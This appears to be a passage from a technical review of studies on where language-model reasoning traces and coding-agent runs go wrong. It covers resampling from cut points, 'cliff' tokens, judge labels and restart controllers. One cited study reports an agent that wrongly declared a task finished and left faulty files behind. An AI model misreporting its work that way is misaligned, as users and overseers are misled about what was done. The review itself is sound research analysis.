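An ordinary vote needs p above 50%, while the weighted vote needs only about 25% with the science figures for GPT-OSS-120B. These thresholds assume two possible answers. Real problems have more, but in the median case the method still matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with 4.6 times fewer tokens.

On the science problems, between 34% and 55% of continuations from correct traces also ended in a different answer, depending on the model, even though the text already contained three quarters of a successful solution.

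## Whether the error was a chance draw or the model's settled preference

Resampling from just before an error helps only if the model does something different the second time. Ko and colleagues show a trace in which Llama-3.1-8B factorises 1,092 as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, where one of the 7s should be a 3. If the model gave that 7 a probability of 10%, nine in ten new continuations from just before it would avoid the mistake. If the probability was 95%, only one in twenty would, and in about two of every three batches of eight, every continuation would repeat the mistake.

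Let q be the probability of the wrong token, V_wrong the success probability once it is in the text, and V_other the average success probability after the alternatives. The success probability just before the token is then

V_before = q × V_wrong + (1 − q) × V_other

Suppose V_wrong is 5% and V_other is 65%. V_before is 59% if q is 10%, but only 11% if q is 90%. The mistake is equally harmful in both cases, but in the second, resampling from the last valid prefix would rarely succeed, even if the earlier reasoning was sound. So a low success rate before an error can come from a strong preference for the wrong step as well as from a poor approach earlier.

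The same formula gives the size of the drop at the wrong token:

V_before − V_wrong = (1 − q) × (V_other − V_wrong)

In the example, the drop is 54 percentage points for the unlikely token and 6 for the likely one. A large drop can therefore happen only at a token the model had a fair chance of avoiding.

### Entropy at the onset of an error

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

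H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

If two tokens have a probability of 50% each, the entropy H is 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, H is 0.056, and if one token is certain, H is zero. High entropy means that several tokens were plausible, but it doesn't show whether the model drew the most probable token or an unlikely one.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the entropy within each segment of their traces and aligned the traces at the failure onset. Average entropy jumped at the onset, and invalid segments had higher entropy than valid ones overall. This fits their finding that some traces recovered, because resampling at high entropy often produces a different token.

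The link is loose, though. These segments can run to hundreds of tokens, so a high average doesn't identify the token that caused the error. Uncertainty is also common in ordinary text. In the traces that Ko and colleagues studied, between 20% and 32% of all tokens were the model's first choice at a position where entropy was above 0.056, and few of them did any harm.

If the original traces came from greedy decoding, as the reported temperature implies, none of the errors was an unlucky draw, because the model always output its most probable token. A recovery under resampling would then show that its preference for the wrong token was weak enough for sampling to produce a different one.

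### Critical and pivotal tokens

An earlier paper, *Critical Tokens Matter* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2024), looked for the single token at which a reasoning trace loses nearly all chance of success. It sampled 64 continuations from every token in 200 wrong traces, half on grade-school problems and half on competition problems. It defined the critical token as the first one from which all 64 continuations fail and after which the success rate stays below 5%. In one trace the critical token was "owed", and the model was much more likely to reach the right answer when it wrote "paid" instead.

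They found a critical token in 199 of the 200 traces. This is unsurprising, since the success rate of a failed trace has to reach zero by the end. Its position is more informative:

| Critical token compared with the error that people marked | Grade-school problems | Competition problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 33 | 56 |
| The same token | 35 | 13 |
| Later | 32 | 31 |

In the traces where the critical token came later, the model could still have recovered for a while after the visible error. In the 89 traces where it came earlier, resampling from just before the marked error would have succeeded less than 5% of the time, which supports the prefix reading, at least for this model. The text before the marked error may still have contained a slip that the annotators overlooked, or the model may have preferred the coming error so strongly that almost every continuation made it.

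Lin and colleagues then removed the critical token and also barred the model from choosing it again. About 30% of the new continuations succeeded, and more than 90% of the traces had at least one success in 64 attempts. Barring the token is a stronger intervention than ordinary resampling because it can recover a trace even when the model would otherwise choose the same wrong token nearly every time.

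The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) used a less extreme definition. As Ko and colleagues describe it, a pivotal token is one where the success probability changes by more than 0.2. But a fixed threshold doesn't account for sampling noise, which can produce a difference of that size when there are few continuations.

### How the search for cliff tokens works

Ko and colleagues set a threshold that depends on the noise. They sampled 64 continuations from every token position and compared the success rates just before and just after each token, p₁ and p₂. A token is a cliff if

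p₁ − p₂ > 0.1 + 1.645 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 64]

The square root is the standard error of the difference. By chance alone, the difference would exceed 1.645 standard errors about 5% of the time, and the extra 0.1 excludes small drops.

In one trace by Qwen3-4B on an AIME problem, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at a single token. The standard error is 0.083, so the threshold is 0.1 + 0.136 = 0.236, and the drop of 0.35 counts as a cliff. The smallest drop that counts as a cliff is between 0.180 and 0.241, depending on the two rates.

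They applied this to seven models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote one trace for each of 230 problems: 100 from GSM1K (grade-school mathematics), 100 from MATH500 and all 30 from AIME 2025. They found 709 cliff tokens in 358 of the 1,610 traces. This count depends heavily on the extra 0.1, since raising it to 0.2 leaves only 202 cliff tokens.

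### Before and after the first cliff

In Llama-3.1-8B's wrong traces on GSM1K, 60% of new continuations succeeded when sampled from just before the first cliff token, and 23% succeeded when sampled from just after it. Every wrong trace with a cliff recovered within 64 continuations when the token was removed. When the token was kept, the share that recovered ranged from 67% to 100% across the 19 combinations of model and benchmark that had such traces.

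The perfect recovery rate results from the selection described earlier, which excludes traces with little chance of success because they contain no cliffs. It excluded all 30 of Llama-3.2-1B's wrong traces on AIME problems, whose success rate stayed below 5% throughout.

The gap between the two cuts is better evidence, but it is often smaller than expected. Every cliff had a measured drop of at least 18 points in the original search. With the new continuations, the average gap in wrong traces was below 18 points in 10 of the 19 combinations. Across all traces with a cliff, right and wrong, the gap averaged about 8 points for Qwen3-8B and 26 for Llama-3.1-8B.

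Chance probably explains much of this shrinkage. The test controls the error rate for one comparison, but the search makes a comparison at every token. If the true success probability stays at 50%, about one token in 300 will wrongly pass as a cliff, and mathematical traces are often many hundreds of tokens long. When Ko and colleagues compared success rates four tokens apart, using the same continuations, they detected only 41% of the cliffs. They attribute this to success probabilities that fall and quickly rise again, but chance could also explain it, since a falsely low estimate at one position would vanish at the next.

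### A cliff need not be fatal, or look like an error

Of the 358 traces with at least one cliff, 32.4% still reached the right answer. The share was 51.5% for Qwen3-8B and 23.2% for Llama-3.2-1B. Stronger models may recover more often, but they also solve more problems to begin with, and a false cliff doesn't harm a trace.

The Qwen3-4B trace on the AIME problem is one of those that succeeded. At its second cliff, the success rate fell from 0.44 to 0.16. Neither cliff occurred at the visible mistake, a wrong sum of 443. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic, and the success rate rose to 0.80.

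A judge who marked 443 as the first error would therefore have placed the cut after the chance of success had already dropped. Cutting at the first cliff would instead have removed text that a judge considers valid. The two cuts leave different prefixes to resample from, and that alone can make their recovery rates differ.

### Three types of cliff

Ko and colleagues sort cliff tokens by whether the model drew its first choice and by the entropy at that position:

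- A *deterministic* cliff is the model's first choice at an entropy below 0.056, which means that its probability was above 99%.
- An *uncertain* cliff is the model's first choice at a higher entropy, so the alternatives had a real chance.
- A *sampled-off* cliff is a token other than the first choice, at a higher entropy. This is the unlucky draw.

| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Sampled-off share if deterministic cliffs are left out |
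| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% | 34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% | 35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 68% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% | 25.3% | 54.7% | 68% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% | 68% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% | 29.8% | 21.4% | 42% |

(The last column is calculated from the others. A few cliffs in two of the models fit none of the three types.)

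Sampled-off tokens, where the model drew something other than its first choice, make up less than 5% of all tokens in every model but between 18% and 62% of cliffs. When Ko and colleagues replaced each of Qwen3-8B's 17 sampled-off cliff tokens with the model's first choice, the success rate rose in 15 cases.

Within the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, the share of deterministic cliffs grows with model size. Ko and colleagues conclude that scaling shifts errors from chance draws to deterministic ones. If so, resampling from just before the error would help less in larger models, because they would more often repeat the same choice. For those errors, an experimenter would have to resample from an earlier point, bar the token the model chose or switch to a different model.

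However, a deterministic cliff cannot be a real drop. By the formula at the start of this section, a token with a probability above 99% cannot lower the success probability by as much as one percentage point. In this experiment, such a token cannot lower it at all, because all seven models used top-p sampling with p between 0.80 and 0.95, which discards every alternative to the token. Continuations from just before the token therefore always begin with it, so cutting the text before it is equivalent to cutting after it. The measured drops of 18 points or more must come from sampling noise or a technical fault, such as software that splits the shortened text into different tokens.

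The rest of the data fit this explanation. When the researchers resampled, the two Qwen3-8B cuts differed much less than the Llama-3.1-8B cuts, and Qwen3-8B has more than twice Llama-3.1-8B's share of deterministic cliffs. If false cliffs fall on deterministic tokens as often as those tokens occur in the text (69% for Qwen3-8B), a rough calculation suggests that about two thirds of Qwen3-8B's cliffs are false, compared with a third of Llama-3.1-8B's and an eighth of Llama-3.2-1B's.

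Without the deterministic cliffs, the trend with size disappears in the Llama family and nearly disappears in the Qwen family (last column of the table). Larger models may make fewer real slips, so false cliffs would make up a larger share of the total. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect resampling to become less useful for larger models.

### How often a second draw repeats the mistake

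In three of the models, Ko and colleagues found that the cliff token had an average probability of 20% to 29% at sampled-off cliffs and 56% to 63% at uncertain ones. A new draw would therefore avoid the token more than 70% of the time at a sampled-off cliff and about 40% of the time at an uncertain one. Even at an uncertain cliff, at least one of four continuations would avoid the token roughly 87% of the time.

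These figures describe only the mistakes that a search for cliffs can find. When a model is 95% likely to take a wrong step, the success probability is already low before that step, so it doesn't drop much there. The search therefore misses settled preferences, which are the errors that resampling is least likely to fix. Barring the token, as Lin and colleagues did, can reveal them.

Avoiding the token may also not be enough. A model that has a theorem wrong can state the same error in many ways, each beginning with a different token, so the probability of one token can be low while the probability of the mistake is close to 100%. Someone who wants to know whether an error was bad luck should read the new continuations and count how many repeat it.

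One model may favor a harmful token that another would rarely choose. Ko and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the text that came before Qwen3-8B's 17 sampled-off cliffs. In ten cases, the smaller model ranked the harmful token higher than the larger one had. Conversely, of the 52 uncertain cliff tokens that were Qwen3-0.6B's first choice, 24 were not Qwen3-8B's. Continuing with a different model can therefore avoid an error that the original model tends to repeat.

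### Training against each type

Ko and colleagues also tested whether the three types differ as training data. They found cliffs in three models' traces on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, and trained the models to prefer a harmless token at each cliff. Their method, Cliff-DPO, changes the model's preference at that position and ignores the rest of the trace. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K test problems. The figures in brackets come from training on as many tokens as the deterministic set contained.

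| Model | Before training | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.2% | 82.1% | 84.6% (83.0%) | 83.1% (83.0%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.3% | 41.5% | 44.5% (40.7%) | 45.6% (40.2%) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 61.5% | 63.7% | 66.8% (64.5%) | 66.8% (64.0%) |

Training on uncertain and sampled-off cliffs gave larger gains, mostly because there were more of them. With equal amounts of training, the differences shrink to about a percentage point, and the deterministic set does best for Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers attribute the weaker results for deterministic cliffs to the difficulty of shifting a probability of 99.9%, which training lowered by at most 0.06 points. If those cliffs are mostly false, there was also little to gain from avoiding them.

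### Sorting failures without resampling from a cut

If token probabilities could reveal whether a failure was bad luck, an experimenter could decide whether to resample before spending anything on new continuations. Islah and colleagues tried to read this from failed traces. They compared ordinary retries with interventions that change the model's preferences, mostly by mixing its token scores with those of the *ancestor*, the version of the model before it was trained to reason:

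z_mixed = 0.7 × z_model + 0.3 × z_ancestor

Suppose the model scores a wrong token 1 point above the right one, while the ancestor scores the right one 4 points higher. The mixture then scores the right token 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points higher. Changing the temperature cannot reverse the order, because it divides all scores by the same positive number.

When a model samples its tokens, retrying can rescue a failure in which it ranks a wrong token first. A model that gives the wrong token 60% and the right one 40% will draw the right one in two retries out of five on average. Islah and colleagues infer that retrying cannot rescue such a failure, but that is true only of greedy decoding.

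Researchers sorted 1,423 problems that a model had failed at least once in ten attempts, covering code, grade-school mathematics and graduate-level science. For 43%, retrying was enough. For 20%, nothing they tried worked. The remaining 37% were "steerable-hard", meaning that retries failed at least half the time and some intervention had a success rate at least five percentage points higher than retrying.

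Chance can produce the last group, although it sounds like the settled preferences that resampling cannot repair. If each success rate comes from three attempts, as the paper's repair protocol describes, and all five methods have a true success rate of 20%, then 61% of problems would still count as steerable-hard. With so few attempts, at least one of the four interventions will usually, by luck, beat retrying.

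The researchers then used three features of the token probabilities to choose an intervention for each problem. Compared with retrying, this raised the success rate on steerable-hard problems from 16.3% to 28.5% but lowered it by 7.2 points on the rest. Across all problems there was no gain (37.3% against 37.2%). Part of the improvement on the steerable-hard group arises because the group is defined as problems where retrying did badly and something else did better.

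The features separated problems by how well retrying worked. Retrying recovered 65.1% of the problems in one cluster and 39.6% in another. But about 80% of the second cluster came from two small models answering graduate-level science questions, while nearly half of the first came from easier tasks. The features may therefore have reflected the difficulty of the task rather than the origin of each failure.

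In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) studied how uncertainty develops over a trace by computing entropy and four related measures over the first 128 tokens, the first 256 and so on up to 2,048. They then tested how well the measures from each stretch predicted a wrong answer. They call a failure *committed failure* when an early stretch predicts it better than the full trace, and *persistent uncertainty* when the full trace predicts it best. In committed failure, they interpret the end of the most predictive stretch as the point where the model commits to a path.

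They found committed failure in 14 of 23 combinations of model and test and persistent uncertainty in the other nine. The label applies to a whole combination, so it can't identify which individual failures were bad luck. The differences are also small. In the committed group, the early stretch scored an average of 0.013 higher than the full trace, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. It scored higher in all 14 combinations, but this doesn't independently confirm the result, because a combination enters the group only if its early stretch did better.

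A stretch of text can predict failure well without making it inevitable. High entropy in the first 256 tokens may just mean that the problem is hard for the model, and a new continuation from that point might still succeed. Without resampling, Thoria and colleagues could not tell whether the model could still have recovered.

They made 15 fresh attempts at each problem for three of the combinations. If a committed model keeps reaching the same wrong answer, as they expect, agreement between attempts should predict failure poorly. Yet agreement predicted failure far better than the uncertainty measures did in all three combinations, including the committed one (roughly 0.78 against 0.42). Adding the uncertainty measures to agreement improved prediction least for the committed combination, although none of the three gains was statistically clear.

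## The same test on software agents

A software agent is a language model that issues commands, such as opening a file, changing code or running a test, and reads the results. One command and its result make up a step, and a run can take a hundred steps. An experimenter can resume a mathematical trace from its text alone, but an agent's state also includes the files it has changed. To resample from step 10, the experimenter must give the model the text of the first ten steps and restore the files to how they were after step 10.

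Leftover files can cause a failure even when the model never sees the text that produced them. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five agents a request and the files left by another agent that had wrongly declared the task finished, but no record of the earlier run. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the new agents' success rates were 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started from untouched files. When they failed, exactly the same tests were usually failing at the end as at the start.

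Agents also tend to have a step limit, so a continuation from a late cut may fail only because it runs out of steps. Shen and colleagues kept the original limit in their experiment on bug-fixing agents because an agent that carried on would face the same limit.

### Rebuilding the state at the cut

For each failed run, they started a fresh container (an isolated copy of the software environment) and repeated the recorded commands in order. After every step they compared the output, the exit code and the changed files with the record, ignoring values such as timestamps and temporary file names. They discarded a run at the first mismatch. Of the 64 runs they selected, 47 (73%) matched at every step. Most of the others had printed something that changes every time, such as a random token.

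They saved the container at regular intervals so that continuations could start from those points. Each continuation received the recorded messages with nothing added, along with a new random seed and the remaining steps.

Researchers need to compare a rebuilt state with the original run, not only with other rebuilt copies. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states from a benchmark where tools sometimes fail at random. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the stream of random numbers, and adding it removed every difference.

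The final outcome was the same in all 24 states, and a fixed script chose the commands instead of a model, so the effect on a real agent's success rate is unknown. To estimate a success probability, each continuation needs its own random draws, with the same odds, but it doesn't need to repeat the original run's random events. If eight continuations shared a seed, they could all meet the same tool failure, and their success rate would then depend heavily on one random event.

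Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier replay method that reported how closely its restored states matched the original runs. The earlier methods include *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which resamples a single step and measures how the outcomes shift. Its validation used only synthetic examples with known causes.

### Measuring a failed run

The main agent in Shen and colleagues' experiment was Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. It ran without the long reasoning it can write before answering. The 150 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. A run succeeds if the agent's changes pass the project's tests.

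The agent attempted each task eight times and succeeded in 68% of the 1,200 runs. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. The 47 failed runs in the experiment came from 18 of the 21 tasks that the agent solved between two and six times.

This selection leaves out most of the failures. The published counts imply 380 failed runs, of which 280 were on tasks that the agent solved at most once in eight attempts. The difficulty of the task may be enough to explain those 280, which are roughly three quarters of the failures. The results below describe failures on tasks that the agent had a fair chance of solving.

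The sampling had five stages:

1. They sampled eight continuations from the start, from every fifth step up to step 50, from every tenth step after that, and from just before the last step.
2. Where neighbouring success rates differed by at least 25 percentage points, they tested the step halfway between and repeated this to narrow down the drop. They did this for up to three drops per run.
3. They raised the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32.
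4. To certify a point of no return, they looked for the earliest step where the upper bound on the success probability was below 15%. No successes in 24 continuations is enough.
5. They sampled at least 16 continuations from just before and just after each step that a judge had marked as the first mistake.

This took 15,576 continuations, or 331 per run. They then fitted a curve that can only stay level or fall and called the step with the largest drop the *decisive step*.

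### Judges' labels and measured drops

Four language models judged the failed runs, mixed with ten successful runs that were not marked as successful. Each judge had to identify the earliest thought or action that was wrong given the evidence at the time and that contributed to a wrong outcome, or answer that there was no mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human annotator with a software background labelled 30 of the failed runs and the same ten successful ones.

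| Source | "No mistake" on failed runs | Before the decisive drop | At it | After it | No measured drop at the marked step | Successful runs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 23 | 3 | 20 | 30 of 46 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 24 | 3 | 19 | 30 of 46 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 11 | 1 | 24 | 21 of 36 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13 of 47 | 9 | 0 | 25 | 26 of 34 | 3 of 10 |
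| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 30 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 10 |
| Human annotator | 7 of 30 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The four main judges gave 188 answers on failed runs and named the decisive step in only 7. At 66% of the steps they marked, the measured success probability did not fall. The two newest judges marked a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. Those runs may well contain real mistakes that the agent later fixed, but the instructions exclude such mistakes.

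The human annotator was much more careful with successful runs but no better at finding the drop. Of the annotator's 23 labels, 2 were at the decisive drop and 10 came after the certified point of no return. There was only one annotator, so it is unclear how much another person's labels would have differed.

The 66% figure is noisy because many of the comparisons used only 16 continuations on each side. If the true success probability is 30% both before and after a step, the measured rate will fall about 42% of the time by chance. A real fall from 30% to 10% will show up as no fall about 11% of the time. The measured drop was at least 20 points at only 9 of the 162 marked steps, which is more informative than the 66% figure.

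Naming the exact decisive step is also a harsh test, because the measurement itself often misses it. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the curves they had fitted, it found the exact step of the largest drop in 28% of cases and came within three steps in 47%. The two GPT-6 judges came within three steps on about a third of the runs, and OpenAI o3 did so on only 4%. The GPT-6 judges were therefore closer to the measurement than 7 out of 188 suggests.

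A marked step can also be a real mistake without causing a measurable drop in the success probability. As the previous section explained, that probability barely changes at a step the model takes almost every time, however harmful the step is. If an agent has settled on a wrong diagnosis and then edits the wrong file, nearly every continuation from just before the edit will make a similar edit. A judge can be right that the edit is wrong, even though the agent lost most of its chance of success when it settled on the diagnosis.

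Many mistakes do little harm because the agent repairs them. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every local error in 50 failed runs from several agent benchmarks. They found 381 errors, or more than seven per run. Excluding the one error in each run that was labelled as critical, 62% were later repaired by the agents. The first visible error in a failed run is therefore often a poor guide to why the run failed.

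Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, also found that agreeing on a label is different from finding a useful place to intervene. They showed 13 models 62 failed runs from a simulated office and asked each model to choose one step per run and propose a replacement action. They then restored the state before that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue. As a control, they repeated this with the agent's original action and subtracted the resulting success rate. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. Across the 13 models, this improvement correlated only 0.43 with how often a model chose the step that most of the others chose.

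As a control, Canale and Soulis resumed from randomly chosen steps and kept the original action, and the agents still succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this control, a diagnosis could get credit for recoveries that needed no correction. The 51-point gain shows that one well-chosen action can often rescue a run that seemed to fail systematically, although the replacement action came from a model that had seen the whole failure.

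### Cutting at a judge's first error

These results suggest that tests like Zhu and colleagues' can resample from too late a point, because they start just before the first error marked by a judge. Of the 162 labels from the four main judges, 88 came after the decisive drop, and 43 of those came after the certified point of no return. Resampling from just before a label this late will usually fail. The experimenter could then wrongly conclude that valid reasoning led to the failure, when the judge had marked the problem too late.

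Another 67 labels came before the decisive drop. Continuations from just before these labels may succeed fairly often, but those from just after may succeed about as often. A recovery would then provide little evidence about the error the judge marked.

To find where the loss happened, the experimenter has to sample from just before and just after the marked error, and from a few earlier points.

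It is unclear how far this applies to mathematics. A judge can check a multiplication or a line of algebra from the text alone, whereas a judge of a software run may not know which part of the code is at fault. In one of Shen and colleagues' runs, on the plotting library Matplotlib, the decisive step was step 6, a file search that was harmless in itself but followed from a wrong idea about which part of the code to fix. At that step, successes fell from 9 of 32 continuations to none of 32. Three judges instead marked step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full.

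The evidence from mathematics also shows a mismatch, but perhaps a smaller one. In about a quarter of Lin and colleagues' 200 wrong traces, the token where success became very unlikely matched the error that people had marked. That token is defined differently from the decisive step, so the two rates are only loosely comparable. Zhu and colleagues' segments were also hundreds of tokens long, which makes it easier for a judge to pick the right one. Sampling from before and after their labels would show whether their cuts have the same problem.

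### Sudden and gradual losses

Shen and colleagues called a failure a *cliff* if the largest drop made up at least half the total loss on the fitted curve, and *erosion* otherwise. Of the 47 failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. The Matplotlib run was a cliff. In an erosion run on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, six of eight continuations from step 5 succeeded. The success rate then declined over more than twenty steps while the agent pursued a wrong idea about the cause of the bug.

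For most of these agent failures, then, no single step is clearly the cause. The distinction between the two types is also rough. A curve with a true concentration near one half can be classified as either type by chance, and smoothing can merge several small drops or hide a recovery.

The median decisive step came 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit, so the largest loss usually happened while the agent was still exploring the code. Most decisive steps were ordinary reads (81%, compared with 75% of all steps).

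The certified point of no return came a median of 6 steps after the decisive step, but at least 30 steps after it in a quarter of the runs. Based on the published figures for each run, the median point of no return was about halfway through. In Subhnil and colleagues' mathematical traces, the comparable point came 70% to 75% of the way through among failures that had one. That study used a different threshold, token limit and selection of problems, so this may not be a real difference between agents and mathematics.

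A certified point of no return can be wrong. By definition, the success probability should stay below the threshold at every later step, but the search certifies one step and does not retest all the later ones. In four of the 47 runs, the largest drop on the fitted curve came after the certified point. In the most striking case, a run on the documentation tool Sphinx, the certified point was step 76, yet all eight continuations from step 96 succeeded.

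The shrinking step budget affects these positions too. Eighteen of the 47 original runs had reached the 100-step limit, and 62% of the continuations from those runs also ran out of steps, compared with 6% for the rest. When Shen and colleagues repeated the first stage for ten runs with a full 100 steps for every continuation, the estimated decisive step moved later in four and earlier in none. Some losses therefore occurred because the agent could no longer finish in time, even if its approach was still sound.

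This partly supports early-error determinism. On tasks the agent could often solve, the largest loss tended to come early. But an early loss was often only partial, and the step that caused it was usually not the one a judge would call the first error.

### What a restart is worth

Restarting is worthwhile when a fresh attempt with the remaining steps is more likely to succeed than continuing the current one. Shen and colleagues defined the *restart point* as the earliest step where a fresh attempt was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed. Of the 47 runs, 30 had a restart point, at step 7 on average.

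By their calculation, restarting there would raise the expected success rate on these tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the decisive step would raise it to 0.56, and restarting at the certified point of no return to 0.53. Restarting wherever a judge marked a mistake would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the judge.

This comparison favours the measured curves because it assumes that a controller using them never restarts a run that would have succeeded. A controller that follows a judge does restart successful runs, at the rate the judge flagged the ten successful ones. On failed runs alone, GPT-6.1 Sol's labels give a success rate of 0.32, compared with 0.29 for the restart points, partly because 17 runs had no restart point. Restarting every failed run at step 10 does better than either, at 0.37. Most of the advantage therefore comes from knowing which runs will fail rather than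 where they went wrong.

They also ran the restarts, with eight fresh runs from each of the 30 restart points. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. For 13 of the 30 original runs, the restart point was the beginning, where restarting and continuing are the same thing. As expected, the published figures for each run show no real difference for those 13 (26% and 27%). For the other 17, the fresh runs succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 25% for continuing.

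The true advantage in those 17 runs is probably somewhat smaller than 24 points, because the 25% comes from the same estimates used to choose the restart points.

Running hundreds of continuations to decide whether to restart one run is impractical, so a controller needs a signal that takes less compute. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for one in the early text of 147,002 runs by coding agents. They tried counts of the agent's actions, numerical summaries of the text and a small language model trained to predict failure. After 20,000 tokens, these methods were only about as good as chance at ranking successful runs above failed ones on the same task. By then, many of the agents had already run tests, and some had edited code.

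They then used the recorded runs to simulate restarts under a shared token budget. In 216 of 224 settings, letting the agent continue solved more tasks and used fewer tokens on average than restarting. With a cap of 75,000 tokens, restarts guided by predictions did up to two percentage points better than random restarts, but mainly because they stopped fewer runs on easy tasks.

These results are compatible with the gain from real restarts, because resampling measures what the agent would do next, while a predictor has to infer this from the text so far. A drop in the probability of success can be easy to miss in the text. All four judges missed one when the agent on the Matplotlib task turned to the wrong part of the code. But better predictors might find signs that these missed.

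### A weaker agent

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 34% of its runs. They measured 60 failed runs with 20,720 continuations.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cliffs and erosion | 17 and 30 | 20 and 40 |
| Median decisive step | 28% of the way through | 27% |
| Median gap to the certified point of no return | 6 steps | 19 steps |
| No measured drop at the marked step | 66% | 63% |
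| Answers naming the decisive step | 7 of 188 | 14 of 240 |
| Successful runs flagged by the two GPT-6 judges | 8 of 10 each | 10 of 10 each |
| Calculated gain from the restart point | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The comparison between labels and drops gave much the same result, but the positions of the drops are less reliable for this agent because it often ran out of steps. It reached the limit in 43 of its 60 original runs and 58% of its continuations. In all ten runs retested with a full step budget, the decisive step moved later. The restart gain was smaller because the agent needed most of its 100 steps to solve a task, so a fresh attempt with fewer steps had little chance of success.

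Some of its failures began late. In nine of the 60 runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came at the last step, when the agent submitted its work. Most of those nine still had a good chance of success one step earlier.

Both agents are Qwen models that issued commands through the same simple program, and neither wrote out long reasoning before acting. A reasoning model might detect a wrong diagnosis more often, or keep it for longer. The main agent's 47 runs came from only 18 tasks, so a few unusual tasks could have shifted the medians.

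## Restarting failed traces in practice

An experimenter who knows the right answer can pick out the failed traces, cut each one at many points and count the successes. A method for improving a model's answers has to work without the right answer, so it must predict which traces are wrong and where to cut them. It often samples only one new continuation per trace.

The resulting gain in accuracy is only indirect evidence of how many failures are recoverable. The gain may be small because the method cut traces at the wrong points, or large because the method also changes something else, such as when the model stops reasoning.

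### Branching where the model is uncertain

Zhu and colleagues built GUARD on their finding that errors coincide with spikes in entropy. It intervenes while the model is still writing. At each paragraph break, it checks whether the entropy of the next token is above the 90th percentile for the text so far. If it is, GUARD generates three continuations of 200 tokens each: the model's ordinary greedy continuation, one that starts with "Wait," and one that starts with "Let me reconsider:". It keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy, which is the one the model is most confident in but not necessarily the most accurate.

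On eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, GUARD raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 51.3% to 59.8%. The average output grew from about 6,000 to 6,700 tokens. Taking the most common answer from four complete attempts reached only 53.4% and used 21,800 tokens.

However, GUARD stops branching once the model has used 80% of its 10,000-token budget. The next time the model writes "Wait", GUARD ends the reasoning, so the model has to give an answer.

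| 7B model | Average of eight benchmarks | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without GUARD | 51.3% | 33.3% |
| Branching only | 53.0% | 36.7% |
| Branching and late stopping | 59.8% | 60.0% |

Branching alone added 1.7 points, and late stopping added the other 6.8. On three of the eight benchmarks, branching alone did slightly worse than no intervention. Branching may be more useful when combined with late stopping, since removing any one of the three continuations from the full method lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.5 points. Zhu and colleagues did not test late stopping without branching, which would have shown whether this is so. Most of the total gain of 8.5 points disappears when the model can reason until its tokens run out, so the gain does not measure how many errors were recoverable.

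The gain may also be somewhat overstated. Other settings for the entropy threshold and the stopping point gave scores between 54.8% and 58.0% on the same benchmarks. If the authors chose their settings by these scores, they picked the best of several noisy results.

High entropy at a paragraph break is also a weak sign of an error. Jeon and colleagues measured entropy in failed AIME traces by QwQ-32B, one of the models that Zhu and colleagues tested. The median was 0.80 right after a paragraph break and 0.095 elsewhere. The next token is often uncertain at the start of a paragraph, so GUARD probably branches at many points where nothing has gone wrong.

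### Restarting before a predicted trap

Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict from a trace where a wrong commitment begins and how likely the reasoning model is to escape it. Their controller, TAAR, leaves the trace alone if the predicted chance of escape is at least 60%. Otherwise, it cuts the trace just before the predicted commitment and samples a new continuation. If the predicted chance is 10% or less, it also raises the temperature to 1.0 or adds an instruction to rethink the problem from scratch.

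The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics competitions and GPQA Diamond, with four attempts per problem.

| Model | Plain sampling | TAAR | Extra tokens used by TAAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B | 48.9% | 50.6% | 33% |
| 8B | 64.5% | 69.1% | 29% |
| 20B | 67.0% | 68.5% | 39% |
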